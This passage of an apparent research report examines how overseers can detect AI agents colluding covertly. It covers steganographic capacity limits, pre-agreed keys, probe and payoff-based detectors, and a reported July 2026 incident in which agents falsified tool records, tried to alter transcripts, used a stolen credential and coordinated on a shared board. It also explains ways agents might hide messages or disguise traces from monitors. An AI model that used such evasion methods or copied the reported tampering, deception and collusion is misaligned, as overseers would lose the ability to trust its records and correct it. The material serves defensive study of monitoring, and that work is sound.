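Pooling leads to what researchers call the square-root law: the total amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of messages. For small payloads, the evidence in each message grows with the square of the amount hidden in it, so halving the amount cuts the evidence to a quarter. A sender who uses four times as many messages must therefore halve the amount in each to keep the total evidence constant, which only doubles the amount hidden overall. If 100 messages can safely carry 50 hidden bits, 10,000 messages can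 carry about 500, not the 5,000 that a sender who ignored pooling might expect.

The square root law has some experimental support. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in images against four detectors and found that safe capacity grew roughly with the square root of the image's size. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker treats the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems. The law does not apply to perfect systems, whose capacity grows in proportion to the amount of content.

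Agents that exchanged as many messages as those on OpenAI's board would need a very good system to avoid detection by an overseer who pooled their messages. Over 60,000 messages, the formula guarantees that the two error rates add up to at least 0.5 only if each message leaks no more than about 0.000008 nats, 120 times less than in the table. This calculation favors the overseer by assuming that they know which messages to pool and exactly what innocent ones look like.

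A slightly wrong model of innocent content can ruin a pooled test, because the error adds up along with the evidence. Ker found that the detector's average reading on his main set of innocent photographs was only 0.00018 too high, but on some other kinds of photograph it was too high by 0.005 or more, as if every innocent photograph had 0.5% of its capacity in use. Pooling thousands of these readings produced many false positives. Ker could remove the problem by training the detector on the right kind of photograph.

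Suitable innocent examples may be hard to get for AI agents. Anwar and colleagues point out that researchers would have to know which samples of a model's reasoning contain hidden messages before they could collect innocent ones. Normal reasoning also varies between models and training methods, so samples from one model may be a poor baseline for another.

### What perfect security requires

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proved that perfect security is possible for any kind of content whose distribution the sender knows exactly. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the distribution of either. If a sender couples the secret to the visible content, a recipient can learn about the secret from that content, which remains statistically normal. The minimum entropy coupling is the one that conveys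 the most information.

They tested an approximate version on text from the language model GPT-2 and on generated speech and images. The measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while for three earlier methods it was generally many orders of magnitude higher. They conclude that statistical detection may have little value against such a system if Cachin's assumptions hold.

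One of these assumptions is that the sender knows the exact distribution of innocent content, which nobody knows for human writing. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say the assumption is often unrealistic and that what counts as normal can change over time. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that a sender needs less knowledge when each item of content depends only on a limited number of earlier ones, but proves that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable.

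AI agents may find this condition easier to meet than people do, because the innocent content is a model's output. Software with access to the model can compute the exact probability of each next token. However, these probabilities depend on the prompt and the settings. If an agent worked from the wrong prompt, its messages would follow a slightly different distribution from the one the overseer expects, and pooling the messages might reveal the difference.

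The sender and recipient also need a secret that the overseer doesn't have. Otherwise, the overseer could decode the content as the recipient does, or at least check whether it decodes into anything meaningful.

Finally, both must carry out the method correctly, and the content must arrive unaltered. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticises the 2022 method for its bit errors and heavy computation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues kept the error rate below one bit in a million in their main experiments, and such errors garble the hidden message without exposing it. The computation may matter more to an overseer, because even a perfectly hidden message could leave an unexplained delay. At the most efficient setting, the hiding step took about ten times as long as running GPT-2.

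### Secret collusion among AI agents

Motwani and colleagues applied this theory to AI agents in 2024. In their framework, agents, each with its own goal, share message channels, and a monitor watches for collusion. The framework divides steganography into three types according to why the monitor fails to notice it.

| Type | Why the monitor fails | What the agents must have in common | What the agents must be able to do |
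|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying ordinary content | It doesn't look closely enough | A code | Apply the code |
| Complexity-theoretic | Detection would take an impractical amount of computation | A code, model settings, and public keys or a shared generator of random-looking numbers | Sample their own outputs and use cryptography |
| Information-theoretic | The content has no statistical flaw | A code, model settings and a one-time pad | Sample their own outputs, calculate their probabilities, store the pad and approximate a minimum entropy coupling |

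A one-time pad is a random secret key, as long as the message, that the agents use only once. To hide better, the agents must agree on more and be able to do more. In principle, each extra requirement gives an overseer another place to look.

The framework also separates monitors by what they can access. The weakest only reads the agents' messages, like Simmons's warden. A stronger one can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate what the agent would do. Active monitors can insert messages or change an agent's state. An overseer who runs the agents and keeps their transcripts therefore has a large advantage over the warden, who could not read the prisoners' thoughts. METR relied on this advantage when it used the agents' reasoning to interpret messages it could not otherwise understand.

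In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 was much better at steganography than earlier models, but Motwani and colleagues still described the tested models' abilities as limited. The models could find simple focal points and perform some cryptographic functions, but had limited ability to use information-theoretic methods. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models several generations old, and because an agent with tools may not need to do the calculations itself. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) cites newer work by Schroeder de Witt on how tool use enables undetectable steganography between agents.

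Motwani and colleagues found that paraphrasing is not a sufficient defence. A monitor that rewords every message removes signals in the wording but leaves any in the meaning. An agent can still pass on one bit by choosing which of two true facts to report. They also suggested restricting access to certain tools, which would do more to stop agents that depend on those tools.

### What coordination requires besides messages

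The argument for relying on incidental traces starts from what the theorems leave out. The total evidence available to an overseer has two parts:

*D*(everything recorded) = *D*(content) + *D*(other traces, given the content)

Perfect security makes the first term zero but does not limit the second. To coordinate through hidden messages, agents generally have to find each other, agree on a code and a key, use some resource to send the messages, and act differently because of what they learn. Any of these steps can leave a trace outside the content.

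In the University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, Schroeder de Witt similarly warns that people who use the 2022 method still need to take care, because someone could find the steganography app on their phone. For an agent, the equivalent might be a script in its working folder or a tool call that its task does not explain.

OpenAI's agents left evidence at every step, from the notes that first brought them together to the attack itself. But they made little effort to hide from humans, so the incident doesn't show how much evidence careful agents would leave.

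The steps also require less extra activity than they may seem to. Agents on the same team already know about each other and may be allowed to exchange messages all day. If they hide the secret in those messages, they need no new contact or extra channel. They still need computation to encode and decode the secret, but the overseer can observe this computation only if it produces a tool call, a delay or an unusual amount of text. *Whispering Agents* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes covert signalling through the pattern of agents' actions, so agents may also be able to disguise some of the traces around a message.

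### Secrets agreed in advance

Agents may have agreed on a key before the overseer started watching. A person who set up both agents could have put the same random string in their configuration files, or the agents could have saved one during an earlier task. Either would have left a trace, but in older records that the overseer may have deleted or may not think to check.

A one-time pad also runs out. With a pad of 10,000 bits, two agents can exchange about 1,250 characters of ordinary text before they need another. The agents also have to store the pad somewhere, and a long random string in an agent's notes would be suspicious. They could avoid this by expanding a short key into a long random-looking one. They would lose the guarantee of secrecy against an overseer with unlimited computing power, but no real overseer has that, so the loss may not matter much.

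Public-key methods weaken the argument further because they remove the need for a shared secret. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, analyse systems in which the sender needs only the recipient's public key, which the overseer may also know. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cites work on AI agents that exchange a key within a conversation that an observer can't distinguish from an ordinary one. The overseer should therefore not expect to find a separate moment when the agents agreed on a key. Both approaches still require the agents to share a procedure, and the overseer may find evidence of it in their prompts, code or reasoning.

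Agents may not need an explicit agreement to communicate covertly. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that they can learn to do so through repeated interaction, without a codebook. The evidence would then be spread over many earlier exchanges, none of which would have to contain anything like a key.

### Codes that copies of a model would both choose

Copies of one model may be able to settle on a code without contact by relying on a focal point. If two copies would both think of using "Done" for yes and "Finished" for no, they don't need to negotiate the code, so they leave no record of a negotiation.

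Focal points work better for codes than for keys, because a key must be unpredictable to the overseer and a focal point must be predictable for both agents to choose it. An overseer with access to the same model can ask other copies which code or key they would choose and try the most common answers. Irregular's password experiment suggests that a key chosen this way would be easy to guess. Asking copies could fail if the agents based their choice on information the overseer lacks, or if the copies answered differently because the overseer was asking.

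The objection is stronger when the agents exchange no messages. Suppose two copies of a model, working in separate sandboxes, each approve the other's faulty code because each expects the other to do the same. They leave no trace of contact for an overseer to find. Copies run in isolation would also approve the faulty code, so the matching approvals are not evidence of communication. But the overseer would learn from those isolated runs that the model approves faulty code, and could try to correct that without proving contact.

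### Behaviour that looks ordinary

Anwar and colleagues argue that a hidden message is useful only if it changes what the recipient does. An overseer can test for this effect even when the message is perfectly secure. The overseer gives the same message to the suspected recipient and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, then measures how much it helps each with a task.

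For example, suppose both models solve 50% of a set of problems without the message. With the message, the suspect solves 90% and the trusted model 60%. The message raises the suspect's score by 40 percentage points and the trusted model's by 10, so only the suspect gets the other 30 points of benefit. Anwar and colleagues call this difference the steganographic gap.

The test requires the overseer to intercept the message, replay it safely and see its effects within the test. It will miss a hidden instruction to do something next week. It will also miss information unrelated to the chosen task, so an overseer who tests for help with mathematics may overlook a hidden warning that the agents are being watched. The test can also wrongly implicate a suspect, because a trusted model that is worse than the suspect at understanding ordinary text may gain less from an innocent message.

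Without a replay, the overseer has to recognise the change in behaviour by observing the agents' normal work. Each agent's actions may look ordinary, but coordination can still show up in how well the two agents' actions match. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between two equally reasonable suppliers. They will match half the time if they choose independently and every time if they secretly agree on each choice, so each match doubles the odds of coordination. Ten matches in a row multiply the odds by 1,024. Each choice provides about 0.69 nats of evidence, nearly 700 times as much as each message in the earlier table.

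This evidence weakens quickly if the agents have a common cause or coordinate only occasionally. If two copies of the model would choose the same supplier 95% of the time anyway, ten matches in a row multiply the odds of coordination by only 1.7. If the agents start from a 50% match rate but coordinate on just one choice in 50, they will match 51% of the time, and each choice provides only 0.0002 nats of evidence. Even after 1,000 choices, any test based on these matches would have false positive and miss rates that add up to at least 0.68.

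As with bid rigging, the use of private information is better evidence of coordination than matching behavior. A single action based on the contents of a file that only the agent's partner has opened can outweigh thousands of matching orders.

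## How well have experiments detected collusion among AI agents?

Researchers usually test a detector by telling some agents to collude, giving honest agents the same task, and checking whether the detector can tell the two groups apart. Detectors made almost no mistakes in some of these experiments, mostly when they could read the agents' internal activations or compare an agent's behaviour with and without a suspected message. None of the experiments measures what an overseer could learn from incidental traces alone, such as timing or reused identifiers.

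### Activations in committee votes

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark in which four agents form a committee and choose between two options. In the collusion runs, two of the four have secret instructions to push for the worse option, and they can talk in private before the discussion starts. In the control runs, all four are honest. One committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. The colluders know that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they have to argue for that patient on clinical grounds.

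The benchmark has 50 of these scenarios, each run both ways. Rose and colleagues kept 36 of the collusion runs, in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed signs of coordination. They recorded the agents' activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) and trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. The probe gives each agent a score, which is higher the more the agent resembles a colluder. They then tried five ways of deciding from all four agents whether the group was colluding:

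| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score in the group |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier that combines the scores' variance, range, mean and Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that reads all four agents' activations, arranged from highest score to lowest |
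| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between the agents' activations across all six pairs, ignoring the scores |

If the agents score 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. Calculating Deception Split requires knowing how many colluders to expect, and an overseer usually wouldn't know that.

Rose and colleagues tested the methods on committees from fields that were not in the probe's training data. They also applied the methods, without retraining, to two other kinds of task. The first is a set of six settings with a different structure, including a code review, a group of stock analysts and a newsroom. In the code review, one colluder submits code with a security flaw and the other writes a careful review that mentions only cosmetic problems. The second is blackjack, where one colluder counts cards and uses small talk to signal when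 a partner should bet heavily. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Committees | Six other settings | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

In the six other settings, Deception Split worked best for Qwen3, the Asymmetry Probe for Llama and DeepSeek, and Activation Alignment for GPT-OSS. An overseer who had to choose a method in advance could do much worse than the top of each range. For example, Activation Alignment was perfect on Qwen3's blackjack games but no better than guessing in Qwen3's other settings. The GPT-OSS figures are less complete because the model produced usable collusion in only three of the six settings.

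In theory, no single test should be best at detecting every kind of collusion. The best test uses the highest score over time if colluders leave rare but strong traces, but adding up the scores works better if they leave slight traces in every round. An overseer doesn't know beforehand which kind of collusion to expect.

AUROC also doesn't show how well a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. With Llama in the six other settings, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false positive rate of 1%. If one group in 100 were colluding, only about 28% of the groups it flagged would be colluding. Even the 1% rate is uncertain, because these settings had only 36 innocent runs, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 2.8%.

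Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over several rounds. The monitor multiplies the strength of the evidence from each round and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole run. For a 1% chance, the product has to reach 100, which takes seven rounds if each one doubles the odds of collusion. They have not yet tested this at scale, and the limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the monitor has an accurate model of how honest agents behave.

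The probe may partly detect the secret instructions rather than the collusion. All four agents receive the same prompt at the final vote, but the colluders still have their instructions in context. As a check, Rose and colleagues trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. This rules out some accidental differences in the data, but it doesn't test the effect of the secret instructions, because no honest agent had them. The 14 discarded runs would have been a more useful comparison, because the agents in them had the instructions but did not carry them out together.

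Detection was harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen3 agents, AUROC stayed at about 1.00 in blackjack but was between 0.45 and 0.64 in the six other settings.

### Messages and bets in the blackjack games

The blackjack colluders invented a new code for each of their 20 games. In one game, a question meant the remaining cards were bad, a plain statement meant they were neutral, and an enthusiastic remark meant they were good. Rose and colleagues gave language-model judges the table talk from these games and from 20 innocent ones.

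| Judge | What it knew | Colluding games flagged | Innocent games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing specific | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | The card-counting threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing specific | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of committee collusion | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
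| Claude Sonnet 5 | The threat, with examples of card counting | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The messages contained enough evidence for a perfect result, so these improvised codes fell well short of the perfect security that cryptographers have proved possible. But to achieve that result, the judge needed a strong model and examples of the same scheme. The judge that had seen only committee collusion is the fairest comparison with the probe, and it missed nine games.

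The bets also provided evidence of collusion. To check whether the signalling worked, Rose and colleagues calculated how closely each player's bets followed the card count. The average correlation was 0.42 for the colluders who received the signals and close to zero for everyone else. This evidence is weak in a single game, because only 11 of the 20 receivers had a correlation above 0.5, and an innocent player would reach 0.5 by luck in roughly one in ten games of eight hands. An overseer who followed one player through 20 games would have much stronger evidence, because chance variation in the player's average correlation would be less than a quarter as large.

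### Shared information between hidden states

NARCBench's probe needs examples of colluders to learn from. A method from May 2026 avoids this by looking for agents whose hidden states (their activations at a given point) carry information about each other. It measures this with mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) ln( *P*(*x*, *y*) ÷ ( *P*(*x*) *P*(*y*) ) )

Suppose each agent's state is either high or low. If both agents are high in every run, they look identical, but their mutual information is zero because neither state helps predict the other. If both are high in half the runs and low in the rest, their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The method calculates this for every pair, draws a graph in which pairs with more mutual information have stronger links, and divides the agents where the links are weakest.

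In tests with agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method identified the teams that the researchers had programmed, including teams that changed over time. It also correctly ruled out groups that behaved alike without exchanging information, which would greatly help an overseer of many copies of one model.

Agents can have mutual information without any contact. In the GPT-6 Sol experiment, agents that received the same random identifier made the same choice without communicating. If the identifier changed from run to run, their hidden states would probably also vary together, and the graph could link them.

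The evidence from language models is also less direct. The model read descriptions of agents and their teams, and the method found the divisions that the descriptions implied. When a description gave agents team labels that conflicted with how they interacted, the labels affected the result more than the interactions did. Secret colluders are unlikely to have a team label, and any label they do have may be misleading.

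### Actions and their payoffs

An overseer without access to activations can ask whether some agents are doing suspiciously well. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, audited teams of agents that allocated software tasks, transferred hospital patients or scheduled meetings. Each combination of choices had a known payoff, so they could calculate an agent's regret:

regret = best payoff available, given the others' choices − payoff received

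They then compared a suspected coalition with the rest of the team:

coalition advantage = other agents' average regret − coalition's average regret

If the coalition's members lost 1 point each on average and everyone else lost 4, the coalition advantage would be 3.

The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control runs, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the other runs, two agents also had a secret channel and were either told to maximise their joint payoff or given no instruction to collude. Nakamura and colleagues measured coalition advantage and had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the collusion from 0 to 5.

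| Change from the control runs | Instructed to favour each other | Given only the secret channel |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 15 of 19 models | 11 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 15 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. The count of 11 only weakly supports this. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would move up about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more is under 1%, so the effect of the instructions is much clearer.

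Some of the unprompted coordination may also have been harmless. In one example, an agent used the secret channel to tell its partner which task it was taking and suggest they avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of giving two agents more room to talk.

The two measures did not pick out the same models. Their correlation was −0.14 with instructions and −0.24 without, which for 19 models is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Some agents planned collusion in their messages but then often chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who looked only at payoffs would miss these attempts, which the messages would reveal.

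A coalition can also benefit without harming the team's overall result. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources did this when told to help themselves while keeping overall performance steady. The team's total regret stayed in line with honest runs, so an overseer watching only the total would see nothing wrong. Coalition advantage could expose such a group, but only if the overseer already knows which agents to compare.

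### Removing or replacing a suspected message

Some agents may soon communicate without text. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers directly to another, which saves computation but leaves no record in a transcript. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for this channel in simulated auctions, where cartel members tried to keep bids low.

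The attack was a fixed code that the researchers had optimised to make low bids more likely. They also told the receiving agent to expect a private signal and work out its strategic intent. For comparison, they ran the same auctions with no cartel, with a harmless signal, with collusion in public text, with a harmless signal in place of the code, and with the signal blocked.

The detector asks whether a signal is unusual, whether it changes the receiver's bids, and whether it activates internal features that are rare in harmless signals. To judge influence, it compares the receiver's bid probabilities with those from a matched auction, preferably one in which the signal was blocked:

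influence = max(0, average bid without the signal − average bid with it) + 5 × relative entropy between the two sets of bid probabilities

If the signal lowers the average bid from 60 to 50, the first part of the score is 10. The second part also detects signals that change the spread of bids but not the average.

Kaur and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.993 when the sender and receiver came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families. These figures cover collusion both in public text and through the hidden signal, so they don't show how well the detector finds the hidden signal alone.

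A further test with 25 to 100 bidders did isolate it. The influence score separated the hidden attack from the comparison cases perfectly in every setting, while a test of whether the signal was unusual had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.67. The comparison cases included cartel members whose signal the researchers had blocked, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising that an agent had been told to collude. Such recognition may explain some of NARCBench's results.

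This is a version of cutting a suspected channel to see whether the behaviour changes, and it worked very well under these conditions. But the overseer has to know where the channel is, record what passes through it, and have a matched decision for comparison. Kaur and colleagues deliberately link each private signal to the resulting bid with a shared event number, which an overseer could not expect to find on a channel that agents had improvised.

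Having a reference for comparison also mattered in an experiment on images. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (2026), Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang hid signals in images by slightly changing the compressed representation that an image generator uses. They could recover more than 97% of the hidden bits after converting the image to pixels and back. Monitors that saw only the pixels did little better than guessing, while detectors that could use a reference were nearly perfect. Because the researchers built the channel themselves, the experiment shows that agents with the same image model could communicate this way, but doesn't show that they would think of doing so.

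### Detectors that work from outside the model

When agents belong to different organisations, an overseer usually can't read their activations or rerun their decisions. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. Of all the designs, it comes closest to a test of incidental traces.

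The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- mutual information between what agents write and what happens later, such as which supplier wins a contract
- whether a pattern disappears when the overseer shuffles the agents' identities
- unusual wording
- the timing and rate of actions
- the order and content of tool calls

In Ghanem's proposed detector, a classifier combines several kinds of evidence, including timing and tool calls, into one score. The overseer sets the alarm threshold using runs known to be innocent. Ghanem also plans to remove each kind of evidence in turn to measure how much it contributes. The paper's results are placeholders, so nobody yet knows how well the detector works.

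Earlier work that examines models only from the outside does not fill this gap. By Ghanem's account, *Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) also looks for mutual information across repeated runs and does not need access to the models, but its agents have no tools. NARCBench's agents have none either. Agents without tools leave no file names, downloads or tool calls for a detector to examine. *Colosseum*'s agents make tool calls, but the audit uses those calls only to see what the agents chose.

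The theoretical limits on detecting hidden messages apply to this detector too, and Ghanem shows that they tighten when the overseer sees only some of the messages. If the full set provides 0.005 nats of evidence and the false positive rate is 1%, an overseer who sees every message can catch at most 6% of colluders, while one who sees a quarter of the messages can catch at most 3.5%. The calculation assumes that the evidence is spread evenly over independent messages, so the limits could change differently if a single message were especially revealing.

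The experiments also gave agents little opportunity to adapt. The blackjack players knew that someone would read their table talk, but they never learned whether they had been caught, and nobody told them about the probe. Rose and colleagues told Qwen3 agents that they were being evaluated, but the agents still colluded. AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five methods and rose for Activation Alignment. Telling agents about an evaluation is a much weaker test than letting them practise against the detector.

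According to Ghanem, *Audit the Whisper* lets the colluders vary their code, but only within one family of codes. Ghanem's own design goes further. In each round, the colluders try several changes to their code and keep the least suspicious-looking one that still carries enough information. They can switch to timing or tool calls if their wording attracts attention, and they know how the detector works but not which innocent runs were used to set its threshold. This would be a demanding test of incidental traces, but Ghanem has not yet reported running it.

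### Detectors compared by access

The results below come from different tasks with different innocent groups, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But they show how much each result depends on what the overseer could see.

| What the overseer uses | Study | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | Rose and colleagues, blackjack | From 1 of 20 games caught to a perfect result | The perfect judge had examples of the same scheme |
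| Actions and payoffs | Nakamura and colleagues | Coalition advantage rose for 15 of 19 instructed models | The overseer knows the payoffs and the suspected coalition |
| Timing and tool-call patterns | Ghanem | No measurements yet | Innocent runs to set the threshold |
| Activations | Rose and colleagues, six other settings | AUROC 0.48 to 0.93 | Access to every agent's model |
| Private signals and matched decisions | Kaur and colleagues | AUROC 0.993 within a model family, 0.854 across families | The overseer knows the channel and has a matched comparison |
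| Images | Ge-Wang and colleagues | Near chance to near perfect | The best detectors had a reference |

Companies that run their own agents can realistically monitor activations, as can anyone using open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can also monitor them, but its customers can't. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could read its agents' activations, whereas Hugging Face had to work from the commands and other traces on its systems. Outside victims will usually have only such traces, and the experimental evidence for detecting collusion from them is the weakest.

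### Collusion that nobody ordered

In most of these experiments the researchers told the agents to collude, but OpenAI's agents began coordinating without being told to. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) showed that collusion through hidden messages can also arise indirectly from optimisation pressure, meaning training or selection that rewards it. A detector trained on agents that were told to collude might miss collusion that arises this way.

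Instructions to collude make collusion easier to find for at least two reasons. They give all the colluders similar text to process, which may leave similar patterns in their activations. They also encourage agents to discuss the plan. In *Colosseum*, the judge's ratings rose for 15 models with instructions but for only two without them, though this may be partly because agents without instructions colluded less.

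Rose and colleagues tested their probe on a task in which nobody had asked the agents to collude. Two agents reviewed each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault cut their messages short, so neither could check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers classed as collusion, such as accepting work it could not verify. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

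Reading the agents' explanations would have helped even less, since a judge found an open reference to collusion in only two of the 229 cases. But an agent that accepts unverified work may be doing its partner a favour or may just be careless, and Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell which. If many of the agents were careless, the probe was right not to flag them, and its low score is partly due to mislabelled cases.

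They also tried to recreate part of the OpenAI incident. Agents running on GPT-OSS-120b could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. At least two agents read the request in 153 of the 1,152 runs, which had four agents each, and only four agents posted a solution. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the method.

That result is weak evidence about whether the probe would have worked at OpenAI. Rose and colleagues had trained it on Qwen3, whose activations contain 5,120 numbers, and cut these down to match the 2,880 in GPT-OSS-120b. There is no reason to expect the number in a given position to represent the same thing in both models. Also, with only four positive cases, the score of a single case can change the AUROC by as much as 0.25.

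## Can agents erase or forge their traces?

In most of the collusion experiments, the researchers kept the records themselves and gave the agents no opportunity to change them. An overseer of agents with tools can't assume that the records are protected in this way. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents aimed to alter the record of their actions, and some put false entries into it.

### Falsified tool records

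METR used an AI classifier to search its roughly 1,300 transcripts for tampering and found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier seems to have applied a narrow definition. Earlier searches that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer put the figure at around 50%.

At least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained falsified tool records, which show a command or a result that differs from what happened. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", and it arrived without a pause. All the falsifications METR found were small tests. A summary from Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, describes them as easy to notice.

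The agents developed the method together on the message board. At least a dozen worked on it, and nearly a hundred repeated their results. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had added false text to a true result, and two days later they could replace the result entirely. The experiments were risky for the agents that ran them. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent's first success, probably because the agent crashed its own environment.

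The method had two limits that help an overseer. An agent had to take visible steps to set up a falsification, and those steps stayed in its transcript. It also could not change earlier entries. This was a serious problem for agents that had already seen the flag for their task by an illegitimate route, which they called being "poisoned". They tried several other ways to change the record:

| What agents tried | What it could change | What METR found up to 13 July |
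|---|---|---|
| Falsifying tool results | The transcript from that point on | At least 96 transcripts, all small tests |
| Editing logs inside their own containers | Copies that did not feed the transcripts | Common, but with no effect on the transcripts |
| Forcing a container to reset | The latest part of the transcript, along with the agent's own memory of it | No clear success |
| Editing or deleting messages on the board | The board, and any later copy of it | Attempts, but no success |

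METR considers it unlikely that agents tampered on a larger scale without its noticing. These tests fall far short of tampering that hides itself, and METR would expect to find some attempts of intermediate severity if agents had gone that far. It also saw no messages announcing such a success, although it did not search for them thoroughly. This is some evidence against larger-scale tampering, since agents usually shared their advances with the board.

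But METR can't exclude more extensive tampering. A good falsification might leave nothing odd in the transcript, and a successful reset would erase the evidence that an agent had caused it. The search also missed some crude cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the board's founder. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified tool records. METR's evidence ends on 13 July, before agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems. The count of 96 is therefore a minimum for crude tampering, and we can infer little from it about careful tampering.

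OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet METR found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. In the second case, the logs could still contain results that were already false when they were stored. Neither report settles which explanation is correct.

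### The grader that agents imagined

The agents did all this to fool a grader they believed would read their transcripts, but no such grader existed. They got the idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case doing so disqualified them. The second PHASEONE agent, which directed much of the joint work, devoted more than 15% of its assignments to manipulating transcripts.

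The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript would also have seen it. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. METR suggests they may have learned in training not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. They may also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper. Agents often explained a forgery in the very transcript they were forging, which must have made the forgeries much easier to find.

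The agents also made little effort to deceive people. OpenAI agrees with METR and reports little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. In one of the clearer cases of attempted deception that METR found, an agent used a particular stolen credential to request access to a dataset because the account looked more established. Agents reasoned far more often about getting past automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step.

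The record from July is therefore so readable partly because the agents did not think they had to fool a person reading the board and their reasoning. If they had, they might have worked as hard to disguise those, particularly if training had taught them to conceal such things. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident that month, one agent edited some of its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. Anyone who read only the edited posts would have been misled about what it had done.

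### Handles and signatures

On a board where anyone can write, an agent can sign a message with any name, so a handle is weak proof of identity. METR found that each handle usually belonged to one agent, but this was probably because the agents had little reason to lie to one another. An overseer can't assume that agents will stay honest when a false name would help them.

An agent could post under the wrong handle without intending to deceive. At around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent told the board that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. It blamed confusion over handles. Another agent worried about deliberate impersonation and reasoned, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone."

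The agents responded by signing messages cryptographically. In their scheme, an agent generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and posts the public key next to its handle. To sign a message, it uses the private key to calculate a string from the text. Anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the text, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

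The earliest key METR found appeared at 07:33, under the handle CDA23. Nineteen agents had posted keys by 09:51, and together they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. CDA23 signed 90 of them, and three agents signed only one each. METR believes CDA23 developed the scheme largely so that agents could prove who was telling them to wait, go ahead or stop.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that text. The agents created these signatures for one another, but an overseer can also use them to link CDA23's 90 signed messages to one key. That link is much better evidence of a single author than 90 uses of the same name. If the same public key turned up on another system, coincidence would be practically impossible, as it is with a planted random marker.

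The signature does not prove which agent holds the key. METR points out that the scheme had no root of trust, meaning nobody had confirmed who owned each handle before the keys appeared. An impersonator could have claimed another agent's name by posting a key under it first. A signature also doesn't show that a message is true or recent. If a signed "go ahead" contains no date, another agent could post it again the next day and the signature would still be valid. And the scheme protects only agents that check the signatures, but at least one agent apparently acted on a message without checking.

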